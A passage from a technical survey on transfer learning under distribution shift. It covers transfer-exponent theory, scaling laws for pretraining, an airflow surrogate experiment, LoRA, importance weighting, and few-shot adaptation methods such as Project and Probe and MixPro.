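The best-developed theory comes from Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*. They fix a class H of candidate classifiers, for example all linear classifiers on given features. The excess error of a candidate h is its error rate minus that of the best candidate on the same distribution. Write E_P(h) for its excess error on the source distribution P and E_Q(h) for its excess error on the target distribution Q. A number ρ > 0 is a transfer exponent from P to Q if some constant C satisfies, for every h in H,

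E_Q(h)^ρ ≤ C · E_P(h)

The smallest such ρ measures how well success on the source carries over to the target. With C = 1, a candidate within 1% of the best on the source is guaranteed to be within 1% of the best on the target if ρ = 1, within 10% if ρ = 2, and within about 22% if ρ = 3.

A blood test illustrates where a large exponent comes from. Suppose patients are ill if a reading exceeds some cutoff, which the learner has to find. Target readings are spread evenly around the cutoff. In the source, readings just above the cutoff are rare, and their frequency grows in proportion to their distance from it. If the learner sets the cutoff too high by t, it misclassifies a share of target patients proportional to t, but a share of source patients proportional to t². Here ρ = 2, because the source contains few of the borderline patients who would reveal the error.

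The exponent depends on the direction of transfer. Learning from the evenly spread patients and diagnosing the others can be easier than the reverse, although the Wasserstein distance between the two groups is the same in both directions. The exponent can fall below 1, and then a source example is worth more than a target example. This happens when the source has many borderline cases or cleaner labels, as laboratory data might.

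A large distance does not imply a large exponent either. Hanneke and Kpotufe give the example of points on two concentric spheres of different sizes, with classes divided by a plane through the centre. The two sets of points never overlap, yet ρ = 1, because any plane through the centre misclassifies the same share of points on both spheres.

### Converting source examples into target examples

The formula is simplest in a later paper. With n_P source labels and n_Q target labels, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, give the best achievable excess error on the target as being of the order of

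(n_P^(1/ρ) + n_Q)^(−1/(2−β))

The bracket is an effective sample size. Each target label counts as one, and the n_P source labels together count as n_P^(1/ρ). The outer exponent describes how fast the error falls as this sample grows. It depends on β, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the labels are less noisy. The error falls like 1/n at β = 1 and like 1/√n at β = 0. This version assumes the same β for source and target.

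Ignoring constants, a million source examples are worth 1,000 target examples at ρ = 2 and 100 at ρ = 3. So 500 target labels are worth less than the source data at ρ = 2 but more at ρ = 3, and the two are equal at about ρ = 2.2. Adding source data has diminishing returns, since doubling its value takes four million examples in total at ρ = 2 and eight million at ρ = 3.

Hanneke and Kpotufe point out that a learner who knew ρ could reach the best rate with only one of the two samples. A sum of two positive numbers is at most twice the larger one, so discarding the less informative sample at most halves the effective sample size and at most doubles the error. The rate omits such constant factors, but they may matter in practice. Discarding the 500 target labels at ρ = 2 cuts the effective sample from 1,500 to 1,000, which is one reason to consider methods that train on both datasets.

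In practice nobody knows ρ. Training one classifier on each sample and comparing them on held-out target labels can work poorly when labels are few, because the comparison has an error of order 1/√n_Q, which may be far larger than the error a big source dataset would allow. Hanneke and Kpotufe instead keep every candidate classifier whose error on the target sample is statistically close to the lowest, and choose from these the one with the lowest source error. This reaches the best rate, up to logarithmic factors, without an estimate of ρ.

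Hanneke and Kpotufe also consider a learner who has yet to buy the data, when source and target labels have different prices. The learner buys both in batches of growing cost and stops when either sample is sufficient. To check whether the source sample is sufficient, the learner finds all the candidates it cannot distinguish from the best one using the source labels, and compares their predictions on unlabelled target inputs. If the predictions nearly agree, more source labels would add little. The total cost is close to that of buying only the more economical kind of label. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe these procedures as theoretical, and searching a whole class of deep networks this way would be impractical.

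### What the theory assumes

The proofs assume binary classification, labelled samples from both distributions, and a fixed hypothesis class H of limited richness (finite VC dimension). The results are for the worst case among all pairs of distributions with a given ρ, so a particular pair may be easier.

The most important assumption is that the best source classifier is also the best target classifier. Otherwise, the best source classifier has zero excess error on the source but positive excess error on the target, so no finite ρ satisfies the definition. With reversed labels, for example, ρ is infinite and a million source examples count as one target example. For milder disagreements, Hanneke and Kpotufe prove a more useful bound, in which source data can reduce the target error to that of the best source classifier, and only target labels can reduce it further.

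The probabilities p(y|x) may change as long as the best answer for each input does not. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, study this case, with the same inputs in both settings. Their examples include images labelled by many online workers and a few by experts. The workers are less reliable, but their more frequent answer is still the right one. In this setting n_P source labels count as

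n_P^((2s + d)/(2γs + d))

target labels, where d is the number of features and s, at most 1, measures how smoothly the label probabilities vary with the input. The remaining quantity γ describes how quickly the source labels approach coin flips on inputs where the target labels are also uncertain. If γ = 1, the exponent is 1 and a source label is worth as much as a target label, up to a constant. With γ = 2, s = 1 and d = 2, a million source labels count as 10,000. So unreliable labels can be worth having, provided that they are right more often than wrong for every input.

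A large source dataset often consists of many smaller ones, which makes the problem harder. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that with noisy labels, no algorithm can guarantee a better rate from more datasets, even if all of them share the same best classifier, because the samples alone don't show which datasets are useful for the target. A ranking of the datasets by closeness to the target solves this. If β = 1, pooling all the datasets is nearly optimal.

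### Measurements on pretrained models

A pretrained model is a compressed version of its source data, and one can measure its value by training an identical network from scratch. The classic study is Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They pretrained language models of many sizes on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and trained others on Python alone. They then calculated how much additional Python a model without pretraining would have needed to match the pretrained one. This amount, the effective data transferred, followed a power law when Python data were scarce:

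D_T = k · D_F^a · N^b

Here D_F is the number of Python characters used for fine-tuning and N is the number of model parameters. For models pretrained on text, the fit gave k = 19,000, a = 0.18 and b = 0.38. Ten times as much fine-tuning data therefore multiplies D_T, the number of characters the pretraining is worth, by 1.5, but cuts the ratio of D_T to D_F by a factor of 6.6. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the paper's graph shows that pretraining was worth about 1,000 times the fine-tuning data. The fitted formula gives about 475 times, so its results are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

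When Python data was abundant, pretraining hurt small models. They never caught up with models trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model of that size can make good use of. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification and compare it to a bad starting point from which training can't recover. They did not test whether better training settings would fix it, and they suspect that large models may behave differently. Their law is also based on only one target, Python.

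They did not vary the amount of pretraining data either. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) addresses this with a law that includes the number of pretraining steps and a "transfer gap", which determines how efficient fine-tuning would be after unlimited pretraining. A large transfer gap is a reason to collect target data instead of pretraining for longer.

For images, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, fitted the error after fine-tuning as a sum of separate terms:

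error = floor + c₁/D_p^r + c₂/M^s + c₃/D_f^t

Yang and colleagues conclude that the amount of pretraining data (D_p) matters most, then model size (M), then the amount of fine-tuning data (D_f). The exponents r and t were 0.62 and 0.38 for a 100-class subset of ImageNet, 0.41 and 0.36 for TinyImageNet, and 0.61 and 0.59 for CIFAR-100.

The fits do not support this ranking well. The importance of a term depends on its constant as well as its exponent, and in three of the four datasets the exponent for model size is larger than the one for pretraining data. On CIFAR-10, the exponent for pretraining data, r, is 10.1, so doubling those data would shrink their term more than a thousandfold. This is more likely a fault of the fit than a law. Two of the targets are also subsets of ImageNet, and the pretraining set is named after a 100-class subset but has the size and class count of the full collection.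 Because the equation adds separate terms, it implies that extra pretraining data reduce the error by the same amount however much target data there are, but an experiment on airflow contradicts this.

### An experiment with two shifts

A neural PDE surrogate is a network trained to imitate a slow numerical solver for partial differential equations. In *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) pretrained one on 254,909 simulations of airflow around wing sections. They then fine-tuned it on two target datasets, both using a different family of wing shapes designed to keep the airflow smooth over much of the surface. One target used the same turbulence model as the pretraining data, and the other added a model of where smooth flow turns turbulent. All three datasets covered the same ranges of speed, angle and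 Reynolds number (which describes the flow regime).

In classification terms, the new shapes are a covariate shift. The added flow model also causes a concept shift, because the same wing under the same conditions now has a different correct answer. Both shifts were severe. Without fine-tuning, the errors in predicted lift were 88% and 94% of the average size of the lift, hardly better than always predicting zero.

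Pochinapeddi and colleagues compared the pretrained network with an identical one trained from scratch on the same target simulations, testing both on wing shapes that neither had seen. The gain is how many times as much target data the network trained from scratch would need to match the pretrained one. The table also shows the gain as a number of extra target simulations.

| Target simulations | Gain, new shapes | Worth in extra simulations | Gain, new shapes and flow model | Worth in extra simulations |
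|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.25 | 2,250 | 2.58 | 1,580 |
| 5,000 | 1.56 | 2,800 | 1.86 | 4,300 |
| 10,000 | 1.37 | 3,700 | 1.70 | 7,000 |

With 1,000 target simulations, pretraining helped more under the milder shift (new shapes alone) than under the harsher one (new shapes with a new flow model). With 5,000, it helped more under the harsher shift, probably because the network trained from scratch caught up sooner on the easier target. The harsher shift therefore did not reduce the benefit of pretraining by a fixed amount. With all the target data, about 35,000 simulations for each shift, pretraining reduced the error from 0.0266 to 0.0262 under the milder shift and from 0.0300 to 0.0287 under the harsher one.

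The large dataset was worth more extra simulations as the target sample grew, even though the gain from using it shrank. This pattern resembles the power law of Hernandez and colleagues. A fixed contribution of n_P^(1/ρ) would not grow with the target sample. An exchange rate measured at one target sample size therefore may not hold at another. The result does not refute the theory, which ignores constants and concerns classifiers chosen from a fixed class.

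The order of the gains is more certain than their size. At both 1,000 and 5,000 simulations, the ranges over three random draws of target data do not overlap. But nothing was measured between those two budgets, and other ways of interpolating give gains at 1,000 simulations that range from 2.8 to 4.8 for new shapes and from 2.2 to 3.6 with the new flow model. All the results come from one network design.

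The choice of target examples also mattered. Most of the experiments used many flow conditions for each of a few wings, but spreading 1,000 simulations over 851 wings reduced the error on both targets. For new shapes alone, it also raised the pretraining gain from 3.3 to 4.0, perhaps because the pretrained network had already learned how flow varies with speed and angle and mainly lacked examples of the new shapes. With the new flow model, the gain hardly changed.

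#### How much of the network to retrain

Pochinapeddi and colleagues also compared ways of fine-tuning on 1,000 target simulations. The table gives the lift error for a sample with many conditions per wing.

| What they trained | Share of weights | New shapes | New shapes and flow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.4951 | 0.3300 |
| Normalisation layers and output layer | 0.05% | 0.0566 | 0.0602 |
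| Everything, from random weights | 100% | 0.0537 | 0.0605 |
| Small added modules, original weights frozen | 5% extra | 0.0412 | 0.0487 |
| Second half of the network (decoder) | 35% | 0.0399 | 0.0493 |
| Everything, from pretrained weights | 100% | 0.0387 | 0.0478 |

Adjusting only the normalisation and output layers was no better than training from scratch, so the shift required more than rescaling existing features. Adapters, which are modules added to the pretrained network, did much better. On new shapes, they achieved 83% of full fine-tuning's improvement over training from scratch. When attached to a frozen random network instead, they had an error of 0.1117, so most of their benefit came from the pretrained features.

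Full fine-tuning had the lowest error in all four combinations of target and sampling plan, but these comparisons use a single draw of target data. For new shapes, repeating full fine-tuning with other random seeds gave errors from 0.0360 to 0.0394, and this spread is larger than full fine-tuning's lead over retraining the decoder. The adapters' share of the improvement ranged from about 60% to 93% across the four combinations, with no consistent relation to the severity of the shift.

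### Pretraining helps with extrapolation, not with bias

Sometimes no target labels are available for training, and practitioners hope that pretraining alone will make a model robust. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, fine-tuned pretrained models on one distribution and tested them on another. They distinguish two reasons a model can fail. It may have to extrapolate to inputs, such as photographs taken at night, that are unlike any in its fine-tuning data, or the inputs may look familiar but the fine-tuning data contained a bias, such as a spurious correlation.

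Their argument starts from logistic regression, a linear classifier with one weight vector w. Each step of gradient descent changes w by a weighted sum of training inputs. If the training inputs do not vary in some direction, training never changes w in that direction. The final weights are therefore

w = (a part determined by the training data) + (the part of the initial weights perpendicular to all training inputs)

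Pretraining can affect only the part of the weights perpendicular to the training data, which matters only for inputs outside the space that the data span. For inputs within that space, pretrained and random starting points lead to the same classifier. This is exactly true if the training loss has a minimum and training reaches it. A deep network may not behave this way, so the claim also needs to be tested in experiments.

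Cohen-Wang and colleagues made four artificial shifts from ImageNet. Two of them added nothing new to the test images. In one, a colour tint that had predicted the class in training no longer did so, and in the other, the class frequencies changed. In the remaining two shifts, the test images had an unfamiliar tint or were upside down. For models trained from scratch, they plotted accuracy on the shifted images against accuracy on the original ones, and the points fell close to a line. They then measured how far pretrained models rose above that line. Pretrained models had a clear advantage on unfamiliar tints and upside-down images, and almost none on the other two shifts.

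Results on natural shifts were similar but less clear-cut. Some of the 55 pretrained models scored far above the line on sketches, but none beat it by more than 1.8 points on ImageNet-V2, a new set of images collected in the style of ImageNet. Pretraining gave no real benefit even on the ImageNet-V2 images that looked unlike ImageNet, possibly because those images are just harder. So unfamiliar inputs seem necessary for pretraining to help, but they are not sufficient.

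Bias can make a large dataset worth less than a tiny one. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, and a pretrained model fine-tuned on the whole dataset to recognise blond hair had low accuracy on the group it classified worst. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built a set of 64 images of women, pairing each original with a copy edited to change only the hair colour. Fine-tuning the same model on these images gave high overall accuracy and much better accuracy on the worst group. Networks trained from scratch needed many more such images to reach similar accuracy. The edited images removed the bias, and pretraining allowed the model to extend what it learned from women to men.

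The transfer exponent suggests why sheer size does not help here. A classifier that relies partly on gender makes many mistakes on blond men but few on CelebA as a whole, because blond men are rare in it. More images with the same bias would correct this only slowly. Still, earlier work on language found that pretraining may help a model learn from the few counterexamples in biased data, so "not with bias" is only a rule of thumb.

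### When longer pretraining harms LoRA

The value of a pretrained model also depends on how one adapts it. Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026), in *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, show that a better pretrained model can take longer to adapt with LoRA. In their simplest case, the correct output for an input x is w*·x, where w* is a vector of length 1. Pretraining has already learned part of it, μw*, with μ between 0 and 1, and this part stays frozen. LoRA adds uv, where the number u starts near zero and v is a vector of length 1 in a random direction. If m is the overlap v·w*, the expected squared error for standard normal inputs is

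(1 − μ)² + u² − 2(1 − μ)um

Gradient descent then increases m at a rate proportional to (1 − μ)u and changes u at a rate proportional to (1 − μ)m − u. Both start tiny, and neither can grow without the other. This mutual reinforcement weakens as μ approaches 1. By the formula of Nwemadji and colleagues, the initial search takes about 21 times as long at μ = 0.9 as at μ = 0.5.

The slower model also has much less to learn, since its error starts at 0.01 instead of 0.25. In this linear case, the theory predicts that training takes longer but the final result is no worse, so the damage depends on when training stops. Several common nonlinear functions behaved similarly. But for certain polynomials, the search never succeeds for some values of μ unless one temporarily transforms the labels.

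Nwemadji and colleagues pretrained small image transformers, saved them at several stages, and adapted each with LoRA for 100 passes over the target data.

| Source and target | Checkpoint | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters to clothing | 2 | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Handwritten letters to clothing | 5 | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| Handwritten letters to clothing | 100 | 93.3% | 77.5% |
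| CIFAR-10 to house numbers | 50 | 73.1% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 to house numbers | 100 | 75.3% | 37.5% |
| CIFAR-10 to house numbers | 200 | 76.0% | 35.6% |

The latest checkpoint was the best on the source and the worst on the target in both transfers. Some pretraining helped, since checkpoint 5 beat checkpoint 2 on clothing. These results fit the theory but do not show that its mechanism caused the decline. In the theory, source and target share the same useful direction, but letters and clothing have little in common. The features could also have become too specialised. An earlier checkpoint is worth trying if one is available, although results from small transformers are weak evidence about large models.

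### Testing the four-case rule

Deep learning courses often teach a rule with four cases, based on the size of the new dataset and its similarity to the old one.

| New dataset | Usual advice |
|---|---|
| Small and similar | Train only a linear classifier on the final features |
| Large and similar | Fine-tune the whole network |
| Small and different | Train a classifier on features from an earlier layer |
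| Large and different | Train from scratch, or fine-tune everything from the pretrained weights |

The rule is right that the amount of target data matters. Pretraining helped most when target data were scarce, for both Python code and airflow. But no fixed number of labels counts as small. Under Hanneke and Kpotufe's formula, 500 target labels are few relative to a million source examples when ρ = 2, but many when ρ = 3.

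The word "similar" is a bigger problem because it covers several properties with different consequences. A model can transfer perfectly between two distributions that are far apart, as with the two spheres. CelebA is very similar to the faces on which models trained on it fail, so following the rule would mean fine-tuning on all of it, but 64 unbiased images worked better. Even identical images don't help if their labels are reversed.

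The airflow experiment casts some doubt on the advice to freeze most of the network when the new dataset is small and different. With 1,000 simulations and a severe shift, full fine-tuning had the lowest error, although adapters on frozen features came fairly close. The experiment did not test the advice directly, because it did not include a new output layer on early features. Each simulation also supplies four values at each of more than 25,000 grid points, so 1,000 simulations contain far more information than 1,000 class labels.

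The advice for large and different datasets doesn't settle whether to keep the pretrained weights. In the airflow experiment, keeping them still helped at 10,000 simulations, and it helped more under the harsher shift. The main counterexample is the ossified Python models, which were small and had very large target datasets.

One can often measure the gain, instead of guessing it from the four cases, by fine-tuning the pretrained model and training an identical network from scratch on the same target data at two or three sample sizes. If the gap between the two models closes quickly as the sample grows, more target data will soon make the source data unnecessary. If the pretrained model is ahead but still fails on one group or condition, the next labels should come from that group or condition.

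## Combining old data with a handful of new examples

A handful of target examples is too few to train on alone, and a model trained only on the source data may fit the target badly. Methods that use both differ mainly in how much they fit to the few target labels. Importance weighting fits nothing to them, last-layer retraining fits a whole linear classifier, and other methods fall in between.

### Importance weighting

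Importance weighting keeps the source labels but changes how much each source example counts in training. Under covariate shift, the weight of an input x is

w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

so an input that is twice as common in the target as in the source counts double. Since p(x) times q(x)/p(x) is q(x), the weighted average loss on the source equals the ordinary average loss on the target.

Suppose 90% of the source photographs of animals were taken in daylight and 10% at night, while the target has 20% daylight and 80% night. The weights are 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 for daylight photographs and 0.8/0.1 = 8 for night ones. The table compares two candidate classifiers.

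| Classifier | Error by day | Error by night | Source error | Weighted source error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | 7.5% | 25.0% |
| B | 12% | 15% | 12.3% | 14.4% |

Ordinary training would select A, while weighted training would select B, the better classifier for the target, without any target labels.

The ratio q(x)/p(x) is usually unknown, but one can estimate it by training a second classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs. If the two samples are the same size and this classifier gives an input probability r of coming from the target, the weight is r/(1 − r). Estimating the weights doesn't require target labels, so those can be used to check the result.

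Weighting makes the result depend on fewer examples. A common rule of thumb divides the number of source examples by the average squared weight. In the example, the average squared weight is 6.4, so 1,000 source photographs are worth about 155. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a compromise that raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the night photographs receive 40% of the total weight instead of 80%, and the 1,000 photographs are worth 500. The best λ depends on the severity of the shift, the noise, and how well one can estimate the weights, so in practice one has to choose it by trial, which is a good use for a few target labels.

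#### Inputs that the source never had

The method requires that every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) describes this as the source being "richer" than the target. If the source has no night photographs, then p(x) = 0 for all of them and their weights are undefined. Reweighting the daylight photographs can't help, since they represent only a fifth of the target. If one of 1,000 source photographs shows night, its weight is 800 and it makes up 80% of the training signal.

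Weights can also become too large even when the two distributions overlap everywhere, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) addresses this problem. If a feature follows a normal distribution in the source and its mean moves by δ standard deviations in the target, the average squared weight is e^(δ²). By the same rule of thumb, 1,000 source examples are worth 368 target examples after a shift of one standard deviation, 18 after two, and less than one after three. The average squared weights of independent features multiply, so the overall average is larger when ten features each move by one standard deviation than when one feature moves by three. Plain importance weighting therefore suits mild shifts in a few features.

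### Weights that stay close to equal

Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, avoid estimating the full ratio. Their method, EPA, looks for weights that give the source the same averages as the target on a chosen list of features. Among all such weights, it takes those closest to equal, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another). The solution has the form

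weight of example i ∝ exp(ξ · Φ(xᵢ))

where Φ(xᵢ) lists the chosen features of the example and ξ has one adjustable number per feature. With a single feature that records day or night, this gives the same weights as before, 0.22 and 8. The saving comes with many features. For tables of data, Amoukou and colleagues divide each column into ten ranges and match the share of examples in each range. Ten columns give 100 shares to match, whereas the full ratio would have to cover ten billion combinations of ranges. They also match the distribution of the model's own predictions.

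The choice of features matters because matching only the mean would treat a source with values −1 and +1 as a perfect match for a target with values −2 and +2. If no weighting of the source can reach the target averages, EPA gets as close as it can, so it still returns weights when the source lacks the necessary inputs.

#### Results by size of harm

Amoukou and colleagues tested EPA with XGBoost, which builds a model from many small decision trees. They made 292 covariate shifts from datasets on income, credit and health by splitting each dataset on one feature, such as age. One part plus a tenth of the other became the source, and the rest became the target, so the source always contained some examples like those in the target. In a second group of shifts, they also changed the share of positive labels from 20% in the source to 50% in the target. A third group used census data from different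 US states and years.

After computing the weights, they added trees to the existing model to correct its errors on the weighted data. One control used the same new source data without weights, and another used the same amount of labelled target data. The table shows the average improvement over the original model on the target, grouped by how much the shift had raised the model's error. The error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the label, from 0 to 1.

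| Shift | Rise in error | EPA weights | Equal weights | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | None (fall of up to 0.075) | 11.9% | 12.1% | 11.0% |
| Covariate | Up to 0.106 | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.9% |
| Covariate | 0.106 to 0.211 | 24.5% | 24.2% | 26.6% |
| Covariate and labels | 0.082 to 0.146 | 17.7% | 16.6% | 37.3% |
| Covariate and labels | 0.272 to 0.336 | 6.2% | 4.2% | 49.7% |
| State or year | 0.141 to 0.240 | 13.9% | 12.9% | 27.4% |

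For covariate shifts, nearly all of the improvement came from continued training on new source data, and the weights added at most 1.4 percentage points. When the labels also shifted, EPA still beat equal weights, but target labels helped far more, and their advantage grew with the harm the shift caused. Weights computed from inputs alone can correct only part of a label shift. The target set was as large as the source set, so the last column is an upper reference point for what a handful of labels could achieve.

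#### When equal weights are not enough

The day and night example suggests why weights added so little. There, the weights changed which classifier was chosen because neither candidate was best in both conditions. A more flexible model might be good by day and by night, leaving no trade-off for the weights to affect. Statisticians call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters fits the true relation between inputs and labels, and theory going back to Shimodaira (2000) predicts that weighting helps in that case. Amoukou and colleagues cite several studies in which weighting did not improve flexible models. They also cite Gogolashvili and colleagues (2023), who attribute those failures to tests on well-specified problems.

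To test this, they repeated the covariate shifts with a linear model, which was too simple for the data. For shifts that raised the error by up to 0.153, EPA improved the model by 40.6% and equal weights improved it by 2.2%. For larger rises, up to 0.305, EPA improved it by 25.1% and equal weights made it 0.5% worse. Simpler weighting methods did nearly as well as EPA, so the benefit came from weighting in general.

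The size of these gains is doubtful. The control with target labels improved the linear model by only 6.1% in the first group and made it 8.1% worse in the second. Reweighted source data are a substitute for target data and should not outperform them by so much. Amoukou and colleagues attribute the gap to the mismatch between model and data, but a weakness in how they trained the linear correction would also explain it. The direction of the result is safer to rely on than its size because it agrees with the theory.

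Results also depended heavily on how the weights were used. When Amoukou and colleagues trained a new XGBoost model on the EPA-weighted data instead of correcting the old one, the new model was on average 51% to 65% worse than the original at every level of harm. A new model trained with equal weights was about as good as the original.

### Last-layer retraining for spurious correlations

If the source data contain a spurious correlation, a small balanced sample can be more useful than weights. In Waterbirds, a standard test, a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Xue and colleagues give the composition of its 4,795 training images.

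| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of these images right, but it would get 50% on a set with equal numbers of all four combinations.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed keeping the features of a network trained on such data and retraining only its last layer on a balanced set. This is a linear probe trained on data chosen so that the background does not help predict the label. It works if the network has learned features of both the birds and the background but gives the background too much weight. Xue and colleagues cite several studies that found this to be common.

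To balance the set, the method requires a record of each image's background as well as its label. The rarest combination of the two also limits the size of the set. The Waterbirds training data has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, so a subset balanced across the four combinations has at most 224 images.

With few examples, the new layer can also fit chance patterns. The pretrained networks in these experiments represent each image as about a thousand numbers. With only four training images, many combinations of those numbers separate the two classes perfectly, and most have nothing to do with birds. Last-layer retraining therefore loses its advantage when labels become very scarce, even under a mild shift. It also loses its advantage when the frozen features lack information needed for the target data, as in the airflow experiment of Pochinapeddi and colleagues.

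### Project and Probe

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Project and Probe*, reduce the number of features before using any target labels. The method has three steps:

1. A frozen pretrained network turns every source and target image into a list of D numbers, with D = 1,024 in the main experiments.
2. On the source data, the method finds the direction in this D-dimensional space that best predicts the label. It then finds the best direction perpendicular to the first, the best one perpendicular to both, and so on until it has d directions.
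3. It describes each labelled target image by its d positions along these directions and trains a linear classifier on them.

For the animal classifier, the first direction might separate grass from sofas, because background predicts the label well in the source data. The second has to use different information, perhaps body shape. A few target labels are then needed only to set how much weight each direction gets. Chen and colleagues found this pattern on Waterbirds, where the earliest directions were closest to the background feature, but the first few also captured the bird feature. It took many more randomly chosen directions to capture both.

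The number of directions involves a trade-off. If w* is the best linear classifier for the target and M is the number of target labels, the excess error is at most of the order of

(length of the part of w* outside the d directions) + √(d/M)

plus a term that depends on neither the shift nor d. The first part falls as d grows, but falls more slowly when the shift is severe, because the best source directions are then less useful in the target. The second part is the cost of fitting d numbers with M examples. Keeping 16 directions instead of 1,024 reduces it by a factor of eight.

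In the experiments, a single direction was best for target images that followed the spurious correlation of the source. Targets made up only of exceptions to that correlation, such as waterbirds on land, needed more directions and more labels. So did collages of four small pictures, where all four predicted the label in the source but only one did in each target.

Chen and colleagues used six datasets, with 2 to 128 labels per class on four and 1 to 5 on the other two. They report typical gains of 5–15% over earlier methods when labels are scarce. The table gives accuracy on the two datasets with the fewest labels. Living-17 contains new animal subtypes, and FMoW has satellite images of 62 kinds of land use, with Africa as the target.

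| Labels per class | Living-17, last layer | Living-17, Project and Probe | FMoW, last layer | FMoW, Project and Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.1% | 91.2% | 17.5% | 20.2% |
| 2 | 95.0% | 95.7% | 24.0% | 28.7% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 99.2% | 35.1% | 37.2% |

On Living-17, the lead over last-layer retraining almost vanished at five labels per class. These shifts were easy for the pretrained network, CLIP, since even random directions gave 85.7% accuracy with one label per class. On FMoW, the lead persisted to higher label counts, but accuracy stayed low.

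#### Where the projection loses information

Project and Probe chooses its directions using only source data, so it can discard a feature that matters only in the target. Xue and colleagues show this with three perpendicular directions. In the source, the label affects the first or the second direction, and the third contains only noise. In the target, the label affects the second or the third. The method drops the third direction because it predicts nothing in the source, which leaves it with no information about the labels of half the target examples, however many target labels it is given. Keeping all D directions would avoid this loss, but the method would then differ little from an ordinary linear probe.

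Xue and colleagues tested Project and Probe and found that it did well when the target contained all groups in equal numbers. It did worse than other methods when the target contained only the groups that were rare in the source, and its results were also weaker when source and target came from separate domains, such as photographs and sketches. Chen and colleagues, using a different pretrained network, had earlier found that it beat last-layer retraining even on the rare groups. How severe a shift must be before the method loses its advantage therefore seems to depend on the pretrained features.

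### MixPro

Xue and colleagues' own method, MixPro, uses the target examples before it decides which features matter. It takes each source example and picks a random target example of the same class. It then blends their features:

z = (1 − s) f(source example) + s f(target example)

Here f is the frozen pretrained network and s is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The blend keeps the label that the two examples share. The method then trains a linear classifier on all the blends. With 1,000 source examples and two target examples of the class "dog", this gives 1,000 different training examples, each partly like the target.

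Setting s = 0 uses only the source, and s = 1 uses only the target, as in last-layer retraining. For values in between, a feature that identifies dogs in both distributions keeps its full strength in every blend, while an accidental detail of one target photograph has only strength s. Xue and colleagues computed the best s for a simplified model of a spurious correlation. It is larger when the shift is more severe, because the source data is then more misleading, and smaller when target examples are fewer or noisier. On real datasets, they confirmed that a smaller s works better with fewer target labels.

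MixPro was tested on eight datasets with 2 to 16 labeled examples per class. Three of the datasets, including Waterbirds, had spurious correlations. The others changed the domain, for example from photographs, paintings and cartoons to sketches, or from three camera traps to a fourth in a new location. MixPro beat the other methods by 4.3% on average with two labeled examples per class and by 3.9% with four. The largest gain was 7%.

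The lead shrinks as labels accumulate. On the sketches, Xue and colleagues compared MixPro with LCCS, a method that adapts the normalisation layers.

| Labels per class | LCCS | MixPro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| 5 | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| 10 | 79.4% | 79.5% |

On this shift, MixPro's advantage over LCCS had nearly disappeared at five labels per class, although this is only one dataset and one small network. MixPro also assumes that a class means the same thing in both distributions, and none of the eight datasets tests a concept shift. If the class numbers were reversed, as in CIFAR-Flip, MixPro would blend pictures of different animals under one label, and leaving out the source data would probably work better.

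Keeping the source data can also be an obstacle, for instance when a hospital isn't allowed to store another hospital's scans. Xue and colleagues tried storing only the average features of each source class and blending each target example with the average for its class. This version did slightly worse than full MixPro but better than the other methods they compared.

#### Choosing settings with few labels

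Most of these comparisons favour methods with more settings, because the researchers tuned the settings on extra labelled target data that could have been used for training. Chen and colleagues used a separate validation set of such data to choose the learning rate, the regularisation and the number of directions, and so did Xue and colleagues in their main experiments.

Xue and colleagues therefore repeated some of their experiments with two-fold cross-validation, training on half of the few target examples, testing on the other half, and then swapping the halves. MixPro remained the best method, but accuracy fell, mostly by less than 10%. A drop of that size can exceed MixPro's average lead over its competitors. With four labelled images in total, the choice of settings may matter as much as the choice of method.

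### New classes

All of these methods assume that the source and target have the same classes. If the target has new classes, the source has no examples of them to weight or blend, but the feature extractor remains useful. Cross-domain few-shot learning studies this case, in which both the classes and the appearance of the images are new.

Guo and colleagues introduced the standard benchmark for cross-domain few-shot learning in 2020, in *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*. A model trains on miniImageNet, a small selection of ImageNet photographs, and then receives tasks from four other image collections. In a "5-way 1-shot" task, it gets one labelled image from each of five new classes and has to sort further images into those classes, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy. *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026)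 explains that the collections are ordered by how much they look like ImageNet.

| Collection | Images | Main difference from ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CropDiseases | Diseased plants | Specialised subject |
| EuroSAT | Land seen by satellite | No perspective |
| ISIC | Skin lesions | No perspective, no natural scene |
| ChestX | Chest X-rays | No perspective, no natural scene, no colour |

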